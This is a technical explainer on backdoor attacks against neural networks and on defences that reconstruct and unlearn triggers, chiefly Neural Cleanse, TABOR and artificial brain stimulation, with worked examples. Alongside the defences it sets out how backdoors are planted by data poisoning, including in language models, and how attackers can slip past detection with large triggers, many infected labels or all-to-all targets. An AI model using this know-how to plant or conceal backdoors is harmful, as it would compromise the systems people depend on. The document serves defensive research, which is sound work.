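# Reconstructing backdoor triggers and unlearning them: Neural Cleanse, artificial brain stimulation and minimax unlearning

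## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker or a particular phrase. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor might admit anyone who wears one particular pair of glasses and still identify every other visitor correctly. Researchers published the first such attacks on neural networks in 2017, mostly against image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In one family of later defences, the defender starts with the finished model, searches for a change to the input that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that change.

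### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic method. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, which is the output they want whenever the trigger is present. They copy some of the training images, stamp the trigger on the copies, change the copies' labels to the target label and add them to the training set. The network is then trained as usual. Only the trigger reliably predicts the label across the stamped images, so the network learns to respond to it, and it learns its intended task from the other images.

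In BadNets, Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels on handwritten digits, and a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on stop signs. Later papers tend to picture BadNets as a white square in the corner of an image, which comes from re-implementations such as the one in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 defence by Wang, Yao and colleagues. The white square is the simplest example. In *Neural Cleanse*'s digit experiment, it measured 4 by 4 pixels in a 28 by 28 image and was always in the bottom right corner. Across the paper's experiments, stamped images made up 10 to 20% of the training data. The resulting digit network classified 99.9% of stamped test digits as the target label. It classified 98.54% of unstamped digits correctly, against 98.88% for a network trained without the poison. A user who checks such a network on held-out test images sees nothing wrong,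 because none of them carries the square.

An attacker can succeed by poisoning much less than a tenth of the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, reached success rates above 90% with about 50 poisoned photographs in a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000. In the pretraining experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

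A backdoor can also have more than one target label. Gu and colleagues trained an all-to-all version, in which the trigger makes the network classify each digit as the next one up, so all ten labels are targets. It worked on more than 99% of digits stamped with the trigger. This variant is a problem for any defence that looks for one label that stands out from the others.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

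Two rates describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes inputs whose true label is already the target label from the attack success rate.

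Suppose a test set has 1,000 digits, 100 of each, and the backdoor's target label is 4. If the model labels 985 of the unstamped digits correctly, its clean accuracy is 98.5%. The attack success rate is measured by stamping the square on the 900 digits that aren't fours and counting how many the model labels as 4. If it labels 891 of them as 4, the rate is 99%. The fours are excluded because a model with no backdoor, which ignored the square, would otherwise score about 10% just by labeling them correctly.

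A good repair reduces the attack success rate to roughly the level of ordinary mistakes and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Neither number is much use alone, since a model that output 7 for every input would have an attack success rate of zero. Calculating the attack success rate also requires the planted trigger, which researchers have because they planted it themselves, but a defender outside the laboratory does not.

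### What the defender has

The defender has received a finished model and wants to know whether it is safe to use. They have its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so they can calculate how any small change in the input affects the output. They also have a set of correctly labelled examples without triggers, and enough computing power to run and modify the model. They don't have any of the poisoned images, and they don't know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger and target label are.

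The lack of poisoned data makes the defender's task much harder. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a defender with a single triggered input could cut out a fixed trigger, paste it onto other images and fine-tune the model to ignore it. Without such an input, the defender has to recover the trigger from the model.

Papers differ in what else the defender can rely on. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, assume a clean set far too small to train an accurate model from scratch, with only 100 examples in their hardest test. Wang and colleagues ran their search on the clean training set itself, though they report similar results with test data. They also assume that the attacker targets only a minority of labels, reasoning that many backdoors in one model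 would risk detection. Zeng and colleagues do not make that assumption.

Discarding the suspect model and training a new one is sometimes the right answer, but it isn't always possible or effective. The user may have only the model and some validation data, while whoever trained the model keeps the training set. Other users outsourced the training because they lacked the hardware or expertise, and they still lack it. And if the attacker poisoned the training data, retraining on the same data plants the same backdoor again.

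Retraining only part of the network on clean data takes less computation, but it does not always remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of Swedish signs without the original trigger and 61.6% of those with it. A network built the same way from a model without a backdoor showed no similar drop.

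### Kinds of trigger

The defender also doesn't know what kind of trigger to look for, and the formal definition narrows the search very little. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as any function π for which π(x) is within distance ε₁ of the original input x and the model gives π(x) the target label with probability at least 1 − ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are both small. The attack success rate estimates that probability. Attackers have met these two conditions in many ways.

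- A patch trigger overwrites a few pixels with a fixed pattern, like the white square.
- A blended trigger mixes a faint picture into the whole image. Chen and colleagues used Hello Kitty: with a key picture k and a blend ratio α, the image x becomes α·k + (1 − α)·x.
- A dynamic trigger changes its pattern or position from one use to the next, as in the simplest attack by Salem and colleagues, where the attacker draws a random patch each time and puts it in a random place.
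- A sample-specific trigger depends on the input that carries it. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used a neural network to hide a short string in each image as invisible noise, and the noise differs from image to image.
- A feature-space trigger is a transformation with no fixed pixel pattern, such as the vintage photo filter in *FreeEagle* (2023).
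- A semantic trigger is a natural property of the content, so the attacker need not alter the input at all; in one experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the backdoored model labels cars with racing stripes as birds.
- A textual trigger is a word, a phrase or a manner of writing, for instance the inserted sentence "I watched this movie", an example from *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025).

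The boundaries between these kinds are loose, and so is the first condition of the definition. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the picture as its trigger. The warp only moves existing pixels, so a person barely notices it, but Abad and colleagues concede that one cannot always say under which distance such a change is small. A defender who searches for small changes, however, has to decide what "small" means before starting. The search also depends on there being one pattern to find. Li and colleagues argue that the early defences succeeded mostly because every poisoned image in the early attacks carried the same trigger.

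### Mistakes that nobody planted

Neural networks also have weaknesses that no attacker put there. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, computed for that input, that makes the model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues think of these as "bugs in non-malicious models". The change usually has no effect on another image, whereas a backdoor trigger works on almost any image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* explains that an adversarial change exploits the boundaries the model already has between classes, while a backdoor attack moves them.

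Universal perturbations are harder to tell apart from backdoors. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors on many inputs, as a trigger does, but researchers can find such changes in models that nobody has tampered with. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call it a kind of "ghost" backdoor. They note that an attacker can choose any trigger, while a universal perturbation depends on the model, and that triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

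The first of these concerns the model's history, which the defender can't see, and the second is a matter of degree. So a defender who finds a pattern that sends most images to label 4 has not yet shown that anybody planted it. For further evidence, Neural Cleanse compares the pattern's size with the sizes of the patterns for other labels. Whether somebody planted the pattern matters less for repair, because a pattern with that effect is a weakness either way.

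### A different trigger, the same shortcut

The defender does have one large advantage, because the reconstructed trigger need not match the original exactly. Poisoned training creates a shortcut inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign model that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. A change to the input that activates the same neurons should have the same effect as the planted trigger, even if the two look different.

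Wang and colleagues saw this in a face-recognition model whose planted trigger was a square covering 7% of the image. Their reconstructed trigger was less than a tenth of that size and was in a different part of the image. It still activated the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, about half as strongly as the planted trigger did and nearly four times as strongly as clean images did.

Abad and colleagues later described the idea geometrically. They averaged a network's internal features at some layer over a set of clean images, then over triggered copies of those images. They called the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, the backdoor direction. They then searched for other perturbations that produce the target label and push the features along this direction. On image classifiers with four types of planted trigger, they found perturbations that looked nothing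 like the original trigger and still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

This makes the search easier, since many different changes activate the backdoor and the defender needs to find only one, but it complicates the repair. The alternative triggers kept working after defences had cut the planted trigger's success to the level of random guessing, so a defence can disable one trigger and leave others working. I would not rely on the 90% figure by itself.

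The method computes a new perturbation for each image, as an adversarial attack does, and such attacks also work on networks without backdoors. The measured alignment with the backdoor direction is stronger evidence, but calculating that direction requires the planted trigger, which the defender doesn't have.

Two procedures build on the shortcut. In the first, used by Neural Cleanse, the defender searches for a reconstructed trigger, fine-tunes the model on clean images that carry it under their correct labels, and then stops. In the second, called minimax unlearning, the defender alternates between searching for the most damaging change currently available and repairing the model a little. I-BAU, the method of Zeng and colleagues, is an example. They regard the first procedure as a special case of the second that solves the search and the repair separately and neglects how each affects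 the other.

Both procedures start with a search for the trigger. The defender can look for the smallest pattern that works for each label or use the model's neurons to guide the search, and needs a way to limit the computation when the model has thousands of labels. Repair comes next, first as a single round of fine-tuning and then in alternation with the search. Triggers that vary with the input, or that consist of meaning or text, make all of these steps harder. The last topic is how a defender who never sees the planted trigger can tell that the backdoor is gone, a problem already mentioned in connection with the attack success rate.

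## Searching for the smallest trigger for each label

A defender who uses Neural Cleanse doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so they test every label. For each one, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If the pattern for one label is far smaller than the others, Wang and colleagues take that label to be the backdoor's target and the pattern to be an approximation of the trigger.

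### The search

To search by gradual adjustment, the defender has to describe a trigger with numbers that can change gradually. Wang and colleagues use two grids. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image at that point. Stamping an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel and one mask value applies to all the colour channels of a pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0, the image stays as it was. With a mask value of 0.2, an image pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern pixel of brightness 250 give 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. The white square of the BadNets attack has a mask of ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere. The faint Hello Kitty blend also fits the formula, with the same low mask value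 at every pixel.

The defender needs mask values between 0 and 1, even though an attacker who uses a patch does not. If every pixel were either in or out of the trigger, the defender would have to try combinations of pixels. With a continuous mask, the defender can calculate how slightly increasing each pixel's mask value would change the model's output, and adjust all the values at once.

For a candidate label t, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

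ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label t. It is close to 0 when the model is almost sure of t and about 4.6 when it gives t a probability of 1%. The second term penalises size. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, so a solid 4 by 4 square has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets how much each unit of mask costs.

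The model's weights stay fixed. At each step the defender stamps the current pattern on a batch of clean images, calculates the loss, and adjusts m and Δ slightly to reduce it. The defender repeats this until the pattern stops improving.

With a fixed λ, one label might end up with a small mask that works on half the images and another with a large mask that works on all of them, which would make the results hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search to keep the success rate above 99%. They raise it to shrink the mask when the pattern succeeds often enough, and lower it to allow a larger mask when the success rate drops too far. They found that detection didn't depend much on the exact threshold.

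The defender repeats this search for every label. A digit classifier needs ten searches, which is quick, but a face-recognition model with thousands of labels needs thousands.

### Why a planted shortcut should give a small mask

Let δₜ be the size of the smallest mask that sends every image to label t, and |T| the size of the trigger that the attacker planted for t. Wang and colleagues expect that

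δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ

for every label i without a backdoor. That δₜ can't exceed |T| follows almost from the definitions. The planted trigger already sends images to t, so the smallest pattern that does so is at most as large.

The search requires 99% success, which the planted trigger may not achieve. If it doesn't, the defender's pattern has to work on images where the planted trigger fails, and it may need a larger mask to do so. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), Neural Cleanse identified the target label of a conventional backdoor but not that of a backdoor that succeeded less often.

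Neural Cleanse relies on an assumption about ordinary networks, that clean labels need much larger masks. To make a network without a backdoor read every digit as a 4, a pattern has to overcome whatever makes a 7 look like a 7 and a 0 look like a 0, in every handwriting in the set. Wang and colleagues picture the labels as neighbouring regions in a feature space. An image normally has to move a long way to reach a distant region, but poisoned training adds a new direction, the presence of the trigger, along which every image is a short step from the target label t. They also assume that attackers prefer small triggers because people are less likely to notice them.

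Even when both inequalities hold, the search can miss the small pattern. Gradient descent only leads to a local minimum, a pattern that no slight adjustment improves, and a much smaller one may exist elsewhere. The search also returns a pattern for every label, even those with no planted trigger, so the defender has to compare the results.

### The outlier test

For this comparison Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The defender finds the median of the mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is

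|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

For normally distributed data, the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation. An index above 2 marks an outlier, because fewer than 5% of such values lie that far out. The defender flags only labels with unusually small masks, since an unusually large mask just means the label is hard to reach.

Suppose the ten searches on a digit classifier give masks of size 16, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The sorted distances from it are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 81.5, so the MAD is 12.5 and the denominator is about 18.5. The first label has an index of 81.5 / 18.5, or about 4.4, and the defender flags it. The next smallest, at 80, has an index of 0.9. In a test based on the mean and standard deviation, the first label would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because the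 outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation.

The median resists only a few outliers. Suppose instead that the attacker plants a separate trigger for each of five labels and the mask sizes are 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is now 55, between the two groups. Every label is far from it, so the MAD rises to 40.5 and the denominator to about 60. The smallest mask has an index of 43 / 60, or about 0.7, and the test flags no labels, even though the gap between 20 and 90 is easy to see in the list.

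The formula also limits the index of a small mask. Because a mask's size can't be less than zero, the index can't exceed the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. Once the MAD is more than about a third of the median, no small mask can reach 2, even if it covers a single pixel. The test therefore works only if the clean labels' masks are fairly similar in size.

### Six infected models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models and on clean versions of them. Four of the infected models were triggered by the white BadNets square in the bottom right corner of the image. These four classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two collections of faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face-recognition models from the inventors of the Trojan Attack (2018), one triggered by a square and the other by a watermark made of text and a symbol.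 In that attack, the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible, then retrains the model so that those neurons lead to the target label.

All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. In four of the infected models, the test flagged only the target label. It also flagged one clean label in the Trojan Square model and 23 in the YouTube Face model.

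If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2% of clean labels, or 29 of the 1,283 labels in that model, would fall below the threshold by chance, so the 23 false alarms are not very surprising. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because no label in the clean version of the same model reached an index of 2. The sample is also small, with only six models and one infected label in each.

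The sizes of the planted and reconstructed triggers, measured as the L1 norm of the mask, differed by very different amounts:

| Model | Labels | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
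| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

The reconstructed triggers were smaller than the planted ones and worked at least as well. All of them succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, compared with more than 97.0% for the planted triggers.

### Why the reconstruction is smaller or in the wrong place

The size penalty accounts for much of the shrinkage. The PubFig square covers 576 pixels, but the network can evidently recognise it from fewer. A pixel that adds nothing to the success rate still increases the penalty by λ, so the search removes it. The network may also have learned a slightly different shape or colour from the one in the poisoned images, so the most effective pattern may not be the planted one. In the colour models, many pixels of the reconstructed squares were not white.

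In the four BadNets models, the reconstruction was still in the same corner as the planted square. In the two Trojan Attack models it was displaced, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way that attack retrains the network. Tuning a few neurons so strongly also affects others, so a wider range of patterns produces the target label, and the search finds the smallest of them.

Their measurements inside the networks support this explanation. For both the attacker's trigger and the reconstructed one, they listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack models. A defender could therefore find a pattern that works on nearly every image and still learn little about which neurons the attacker's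 trigger uses. This matters for repair because the defender wants the model to ignore the original trigger as well.

Complicated colours interfered less with detection. When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the test still flagged all four models. It also detected triangular and checkerboard triggers on traffic signs.

### Large triggers and many infected labels

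Larger triggers were harder to detect. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, and the reconstructed trigger grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the reconstructed trigger's size was within the range for clean labels and the anomaly index fell below 2.

The limit varies by model because it depends on how large a pattern the clean labels need. Wang and colleagues argue that models with more labels generally need larger patterns, so a larger planted trigger can still stand out. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube Face model but only 18% in the digit model. A trigger with a large mask isn't always visible to a person. A square that covers a fifth of a traffic sign is easy to see, but a person might miss a faint blend with a mask value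 of 0.1 across a 32 by 32 image, even though its norm of 102 is more than six times that of a solid 4 by 4 square.

The attacker can also hide an infected label by giving many other labels their own triggers, as in the second worked example. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. In the other models, Wang and colleagues could detect at most 3 infected labels of 10 for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. The median should stay reliable until half the labels are infected, but the test fails well before then because trigger sizes also vary among clean labels and each additional infected label widens the measured spread.

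When so many labels were infected that the test failed, the search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected label. In the traffic-sign model, these were all smaller than any clean label's. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the patterns by eye, or repair the model for every label without waiting for the test to flag one. An attacker could infect every label in the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models without reducing their accuracy. The triggers became less reliable only in the YouTube Face model, once they covered more than about 16% of the labels.

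An all-to-all attack is harder to detect because the search fails as well as the test. The attack's trigger sends only a fraction of images to any single label, so it does not meet the goal of any label's search.

Several triggers can also share one target label. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same traffic sign as their target, and a single run found only one of them. That is enough to detect that the model is infected, but the defender has to search again after repairing it.

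### Changing what counts as a good trigger

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, found Neural Cleanse much less reliable. They trained classifiers of traffic signs and of ImageNet photographs with backdoors triggered by squares and Firefox logos of different sizes in different corners. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, and it also flagged a clean model. Some of these failures were on traffic signs with white squares from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels, sizes that the Neural Cleanse paper reported detecting. Each group trained its own models and ran its own searches, so differences in either could explain the disagreement. Still, the results suggest that the clean separation in the first six models was partly due to favourable conditions.

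Guo and colleagues looked at the patterns that the search returned when it went wrong. Some were very large or scattered across the image. Others were compact but covered the traffic sign itself, and so worked by hiding the object. A third kind lay over the planted trigger but extended well beyond it. TABOR keeps the basic search and adds four penalties to its loss:

- a penalty on size, which applies to the mask and to any colour left in the pattern outside it;
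- a penalty on scatter, calculated from the squared differences between neighbouring mask values;
- a penalty on hiding the object, which is high if the model can't recognise the image once the masked area has been blanked out;
- a penalty on irrelevant pixels, which is high if the trigger alone, without any image behind it, doesn't produce the candidate label.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the L1 norm in the outlier test with a score that combines size, scatter and three accuracy measurements. They report that, with these changes, TABOR correctly separated infected from clean models in every setting they tested. It still tended to flag some extra labels in infected models.

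TABOR's reconstructions also matched the planted triggers more closely than Neural Cleanse's. For a 6 by 6 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, only 19% of the area that Neural Cleanse marked was part of the real trigger, against 87% for TABOR. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 14% of the planted trigger's area, and in three of the 20 infected models it missed the trigger's location entirely. A displaced pattern can activate the same shortcut, so poor overlap isn't necessarily a failure, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

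These gains depend on knowing something about the trigger in advance. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of images, and their penalties favour compact patterns that don't cover the object. An attacker can violate these assumptions by putting the trigger in the middle of a sign or spreading it over the whole image.

Later work for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran backdoor detection competitions from 2020, made a similar trade. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a search called TopoTrigger that favours patterns with few separate pieces. It also produces several different candidates, in case the first isn't the planted trigger. A classifier trained on known clean and infected models then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect.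 Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Outside a competition, a defender with one suspect model usually can't supply such a collection.

### Searching without a mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, blamed the search itself. The stamping formula multiplies the mask by the pattern, which makes them difficult to adjust together because adjusting either one well depends on the other already being roughly right. A change in Δ affects the stamped image in proportion to m, so where the mask is nearly zero, the search has almost nothing to guide its choice of colour. A change in m affects the image in proportion to Δ − x, so if a pixel's colour is unhelpful, raising its mask value does not improve the trigger.

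In practice the search often produces a trigger made of many faint changes. Tao and colleagues used it to find a pattern that makes a clean network label planes as dogs in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The pattern altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many of them by less than a tenth, and worked on 66% of test images. The faint changes contributed to this success rate, which began to fall quickly at around 150 pixels as Tao and colleagues removed the weakest ones.

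Their method uses no mask. It gives each pixel value two variables, one for brightening it and one for darkening it, and each variable b changes the value by ½(tanh(b) + 1) times the largest possible amount. This expression ranges from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at no change or at full change. A single tanh curve running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero change, where most pixels should stay. The size penalty is the sum of similar curves over all pixels. For planes and dogs, this search needed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83% of test images. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, it changed between 432 and 822 pixels, while Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000, and average success rose from 42% to 62%.

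Those patterns came from clean models, so they show that the new search is more efficient but not that it detects backdoors better. Shrinking every label's pattern by the same proportion leaves the anomaly index unchanged. Detection improves when the target label's pattern shrinks more than the others. This happened with four published models infected by WaNet, the attack that warps the picture slightly. Neural Cleanse gave them indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed them all, while the new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. The benefit was smaller for ordinary patches. When Tao and colleagues added their search to a scanner that already classified close to 90% of 300 TrojAI models correctly, its accuracy improved by 2%.

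### The basic search in 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 version of Neural Cleanse as a baseline. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) tests it and six other existing detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. Later methods based on it have also done well. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, particularly as the models grew larger. They add that searches that adjust the input directly, as Neural Cleanse does, can perform poorly on complex triggers and on triggers that depend on the meaning of an image.

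The original Neural Cleanse penalises trigger size with the L1 norm, which favours small, solid patches. As a result, when *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a faint trigger spread over the whole image, it gave anomaly indices of about 1 on two datasets, too low to flag the backdoor.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports results for Neural Cleanse on a newer kind of model, versions of the image-and-text model CLIP that users have adapted to their own classes. Neural Cleanse found a pattern with a success rate above 99% for every class, in both clean and backdoored models. Success rates therefore could not separate the two, as expected, because the adjustment of λ forces every label to the same rate. Mask sizes were more informative, ranging from 575 to 4,896 for the target classes of four backdoored models, while the corresponding size for a clean model was 9,875. However, a defender with only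 one model has to decide whether 4,896 is unusually small for that model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, suggest that Neural Cleanse often gets stuck because neural networks have so many universal perturbations, which are hard to distinguish from a planted trigger during the search. Their detector instead compares the suspect model with a repaired copy of itself. Both models should be sensitive to roughly the same universal perturbations, but only the suspect model should respond strongly to a planted trigger.

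They also found that on larger models, Neural Cleanse and their own detector were good at detecting infected models but often failed to reconstruct the trigger accurately enough for repair. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it did find one, the reconstructed trigger was close to the original.

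## Using the model's neurons to guide the search

Neural Cleanse tests a candidate trigger by the label the model gives, whereas artificial brain stimulation (ABS) starts from the model's neurons. The defender forces one neuron at a time to unusual values, notes which labels are affected, and then searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron to such values. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) named the method after electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers apply a current to neurons in a living brain and observe the response.

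Poisoned training tends to produce one or more neurons that respond to the trigger. Liu and colleagues call these compromised neurons. They compare an ordinary label to a hill in the network's feature space, and a backdoor to a ridge running across the whole space, because the trigger has to work whatever else is in the picture. A defender can therefore start from any clean image and reach the ridge by varying a compromised neuron, so ABS can work with a single clean image per label.

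### Varying one neuron

The defender runs a clean image through the network and records the activation, or output value, of every neuron in one layer. They then set one of these neurons to x, keep the others at their recorded values, and compute the network's output. Each label's score is then a function of x. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the score for "car" is 0.1. When the defender raises the activation to about 70, the score jumps to 1.2 and the predicted label changes to "car".

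In a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, this function consists of straight segments. With its other inputs fixed, a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(w·x + c), where x is the input that varies, w is its weight and c is a constant. The result is flat on one side of x = −c/w and slopes on the other. The layer after that adds several of these bent lines into another bent line, and its ReLU can add a bend where the sum crosses zero.

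Suppose two neurons in the next layer compute g = ReLU(2x − 4) and h = ReLU(x − 5), and a neuron in the layer after that computes ReLU(g − 3h + 1). Below x = 2, g and h are zero, so the last neuron outputs 1. Between 2 and 5 its output is 2x − 3, which rises to 7. Above 5 its output is 12 − x, which falls to zero at x = 12 and stays there. The first of these layers produced the bends at 2 and 5, and the second added the one at 12. The defender is looking for features like the peak at 5.

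In principle, the defender could find the exact peak by calculating every bend. But a layer of N neurons can add up to about N bends to each existing segment, so k layers can produce on the order of Nᵏ bends. Real networks have far fewer, yet the exact calculation still took hours on a complex model such as a ResNet.

Liu and colleagues therefore sample the curve. They start at the activation recorded on the clean image and move in both directions, down towards zero, the lowest value a ReLU can output, and up without a fixed limit. If three neighbouring samples don't lie close to a straight line, they take more samples between them. Once every label's curve has kept a constant slope for several samples, they check a few points further out and then stop.

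A narrow peak could still fall between three samples that happen to line up. To make this less likely, Liu and colleagues sample the labels' curves at slightly different values of x. The curves tend to bend in the same places because they depend on the same intermediate neurons. A bend on one label's curve can therefore reveal a peak that the samples missed on another's.

### Choosing the suspects

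Neurons for ordinary features also raise the scores of labels, so a peak alone doesn't make a neuron suspicious. For each neuron and label, the defender measures the lift on every clean image that doesn't already belong to the label. The lift is the highest point of the curve minus the label's score on the unaltered image. The defender keeps the smallest lift for each label, since a backdoor should work on every image, then scores the neuron by the gap between the two labels with the highest minimums.

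The following invented example has three neurons, three clean images and two labels that the neurons affect.

| Neuron | Lifts for "car" | Minimum | Lifts for "truck" | Minimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 10 | 9 | 8, 13, 11 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8, 7, 9 | 7 | 1, 4, 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 20, 0.5, 15 | 0.5 | 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neuron A has the largest minimum lift but raises both labels almost equally, so it probably responds to something that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. Neuron C has the largest single lift but has almost no effect on the second image. Neuron B scores highest because it reliably lifts one label and hardly affects the other. In practice, Liu and colleagues keep the ten highest-scoring neurons of each model.

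### From a neuron to a trigger

Some of the ten neurons will be false alarms, because the defender has set their activations by hand to values that no image may produce. In a backdoored digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found a benign neuron and a compromised one with similar curves. The benign neuron's activation never rose above 1.8 on any image, clean or poisoned, which was too low to have any effect, while the compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4 on a poisoned image.

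The next step is therefore to look for an input pattern that activates the candidate neuron. ABS stamps patterns with a mask m in the same way as Neural Cleanse, turning an image x into x′, but it minimises a different loss:

w₁·D − w₂·A + w₃·|m| − w₄·SSIM(x, x′)

- A is the activation of the candidate neuron. Its minus sign means that the search tries to raise it.
- D is the change that the pattern causes in the other neurons of the same layer. Keeping it small reproduces the conditions of the stimulation test, in which those neurons stayed fixed.
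- |m| is the size of the mask, with a heavy extra penalty above a maximum that the defender sets.
- SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two images are, between −1 and 1. It keeps the altered image recognisable and matters mainly for photo filters.

D separates compromised neurons from benign ones. Neurons in a well-trained network usually respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a pattern that excites a benign neuron also disturbs many others. A compromised neuron has to respond to the trigger regardless of the rest of the image, so a pattern can excite it while disturbing other neurons less.

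The loss doesn't include the target label. The defender tests the finished pattern on held-out clean images and measures how often the model assigns them the same label. They then compare this success rate with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons, and call the model backdoored if the candidate neuron's rate is an outlier.

For photo filters, the defender replaces the mask with a transformation. Each new pixel is a weighted combination of the original pixel and the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around it. The defender searches for one set of weights that works on all images. This can imitate the two Instagram filters in the experiments, but not more complex transformations. The Nashville filter yellows the picture and increases its contrast, and the Gotham filter makes it black and white with a bluish tint.

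The balance between the terms matters little for patches. On one network type, changing w₂ or w₃ a hundredfold in either direction left the average success rate at 98%. But for filters, raising w₄, the weight on similarity, to ten times its default cut the rate to 25%, presumably because the search could then hardly change the image.

### Results on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 benign models, far more than the handful in most earlier work. The models covered six datasets and seven network designs. Seven of the backdoored models came from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues trained the other 170, using five patches, two faint perturbations and the two filters, and poisoning as little as 1% of the training data for some patch and filter models. They gave ABS one clean image per label.

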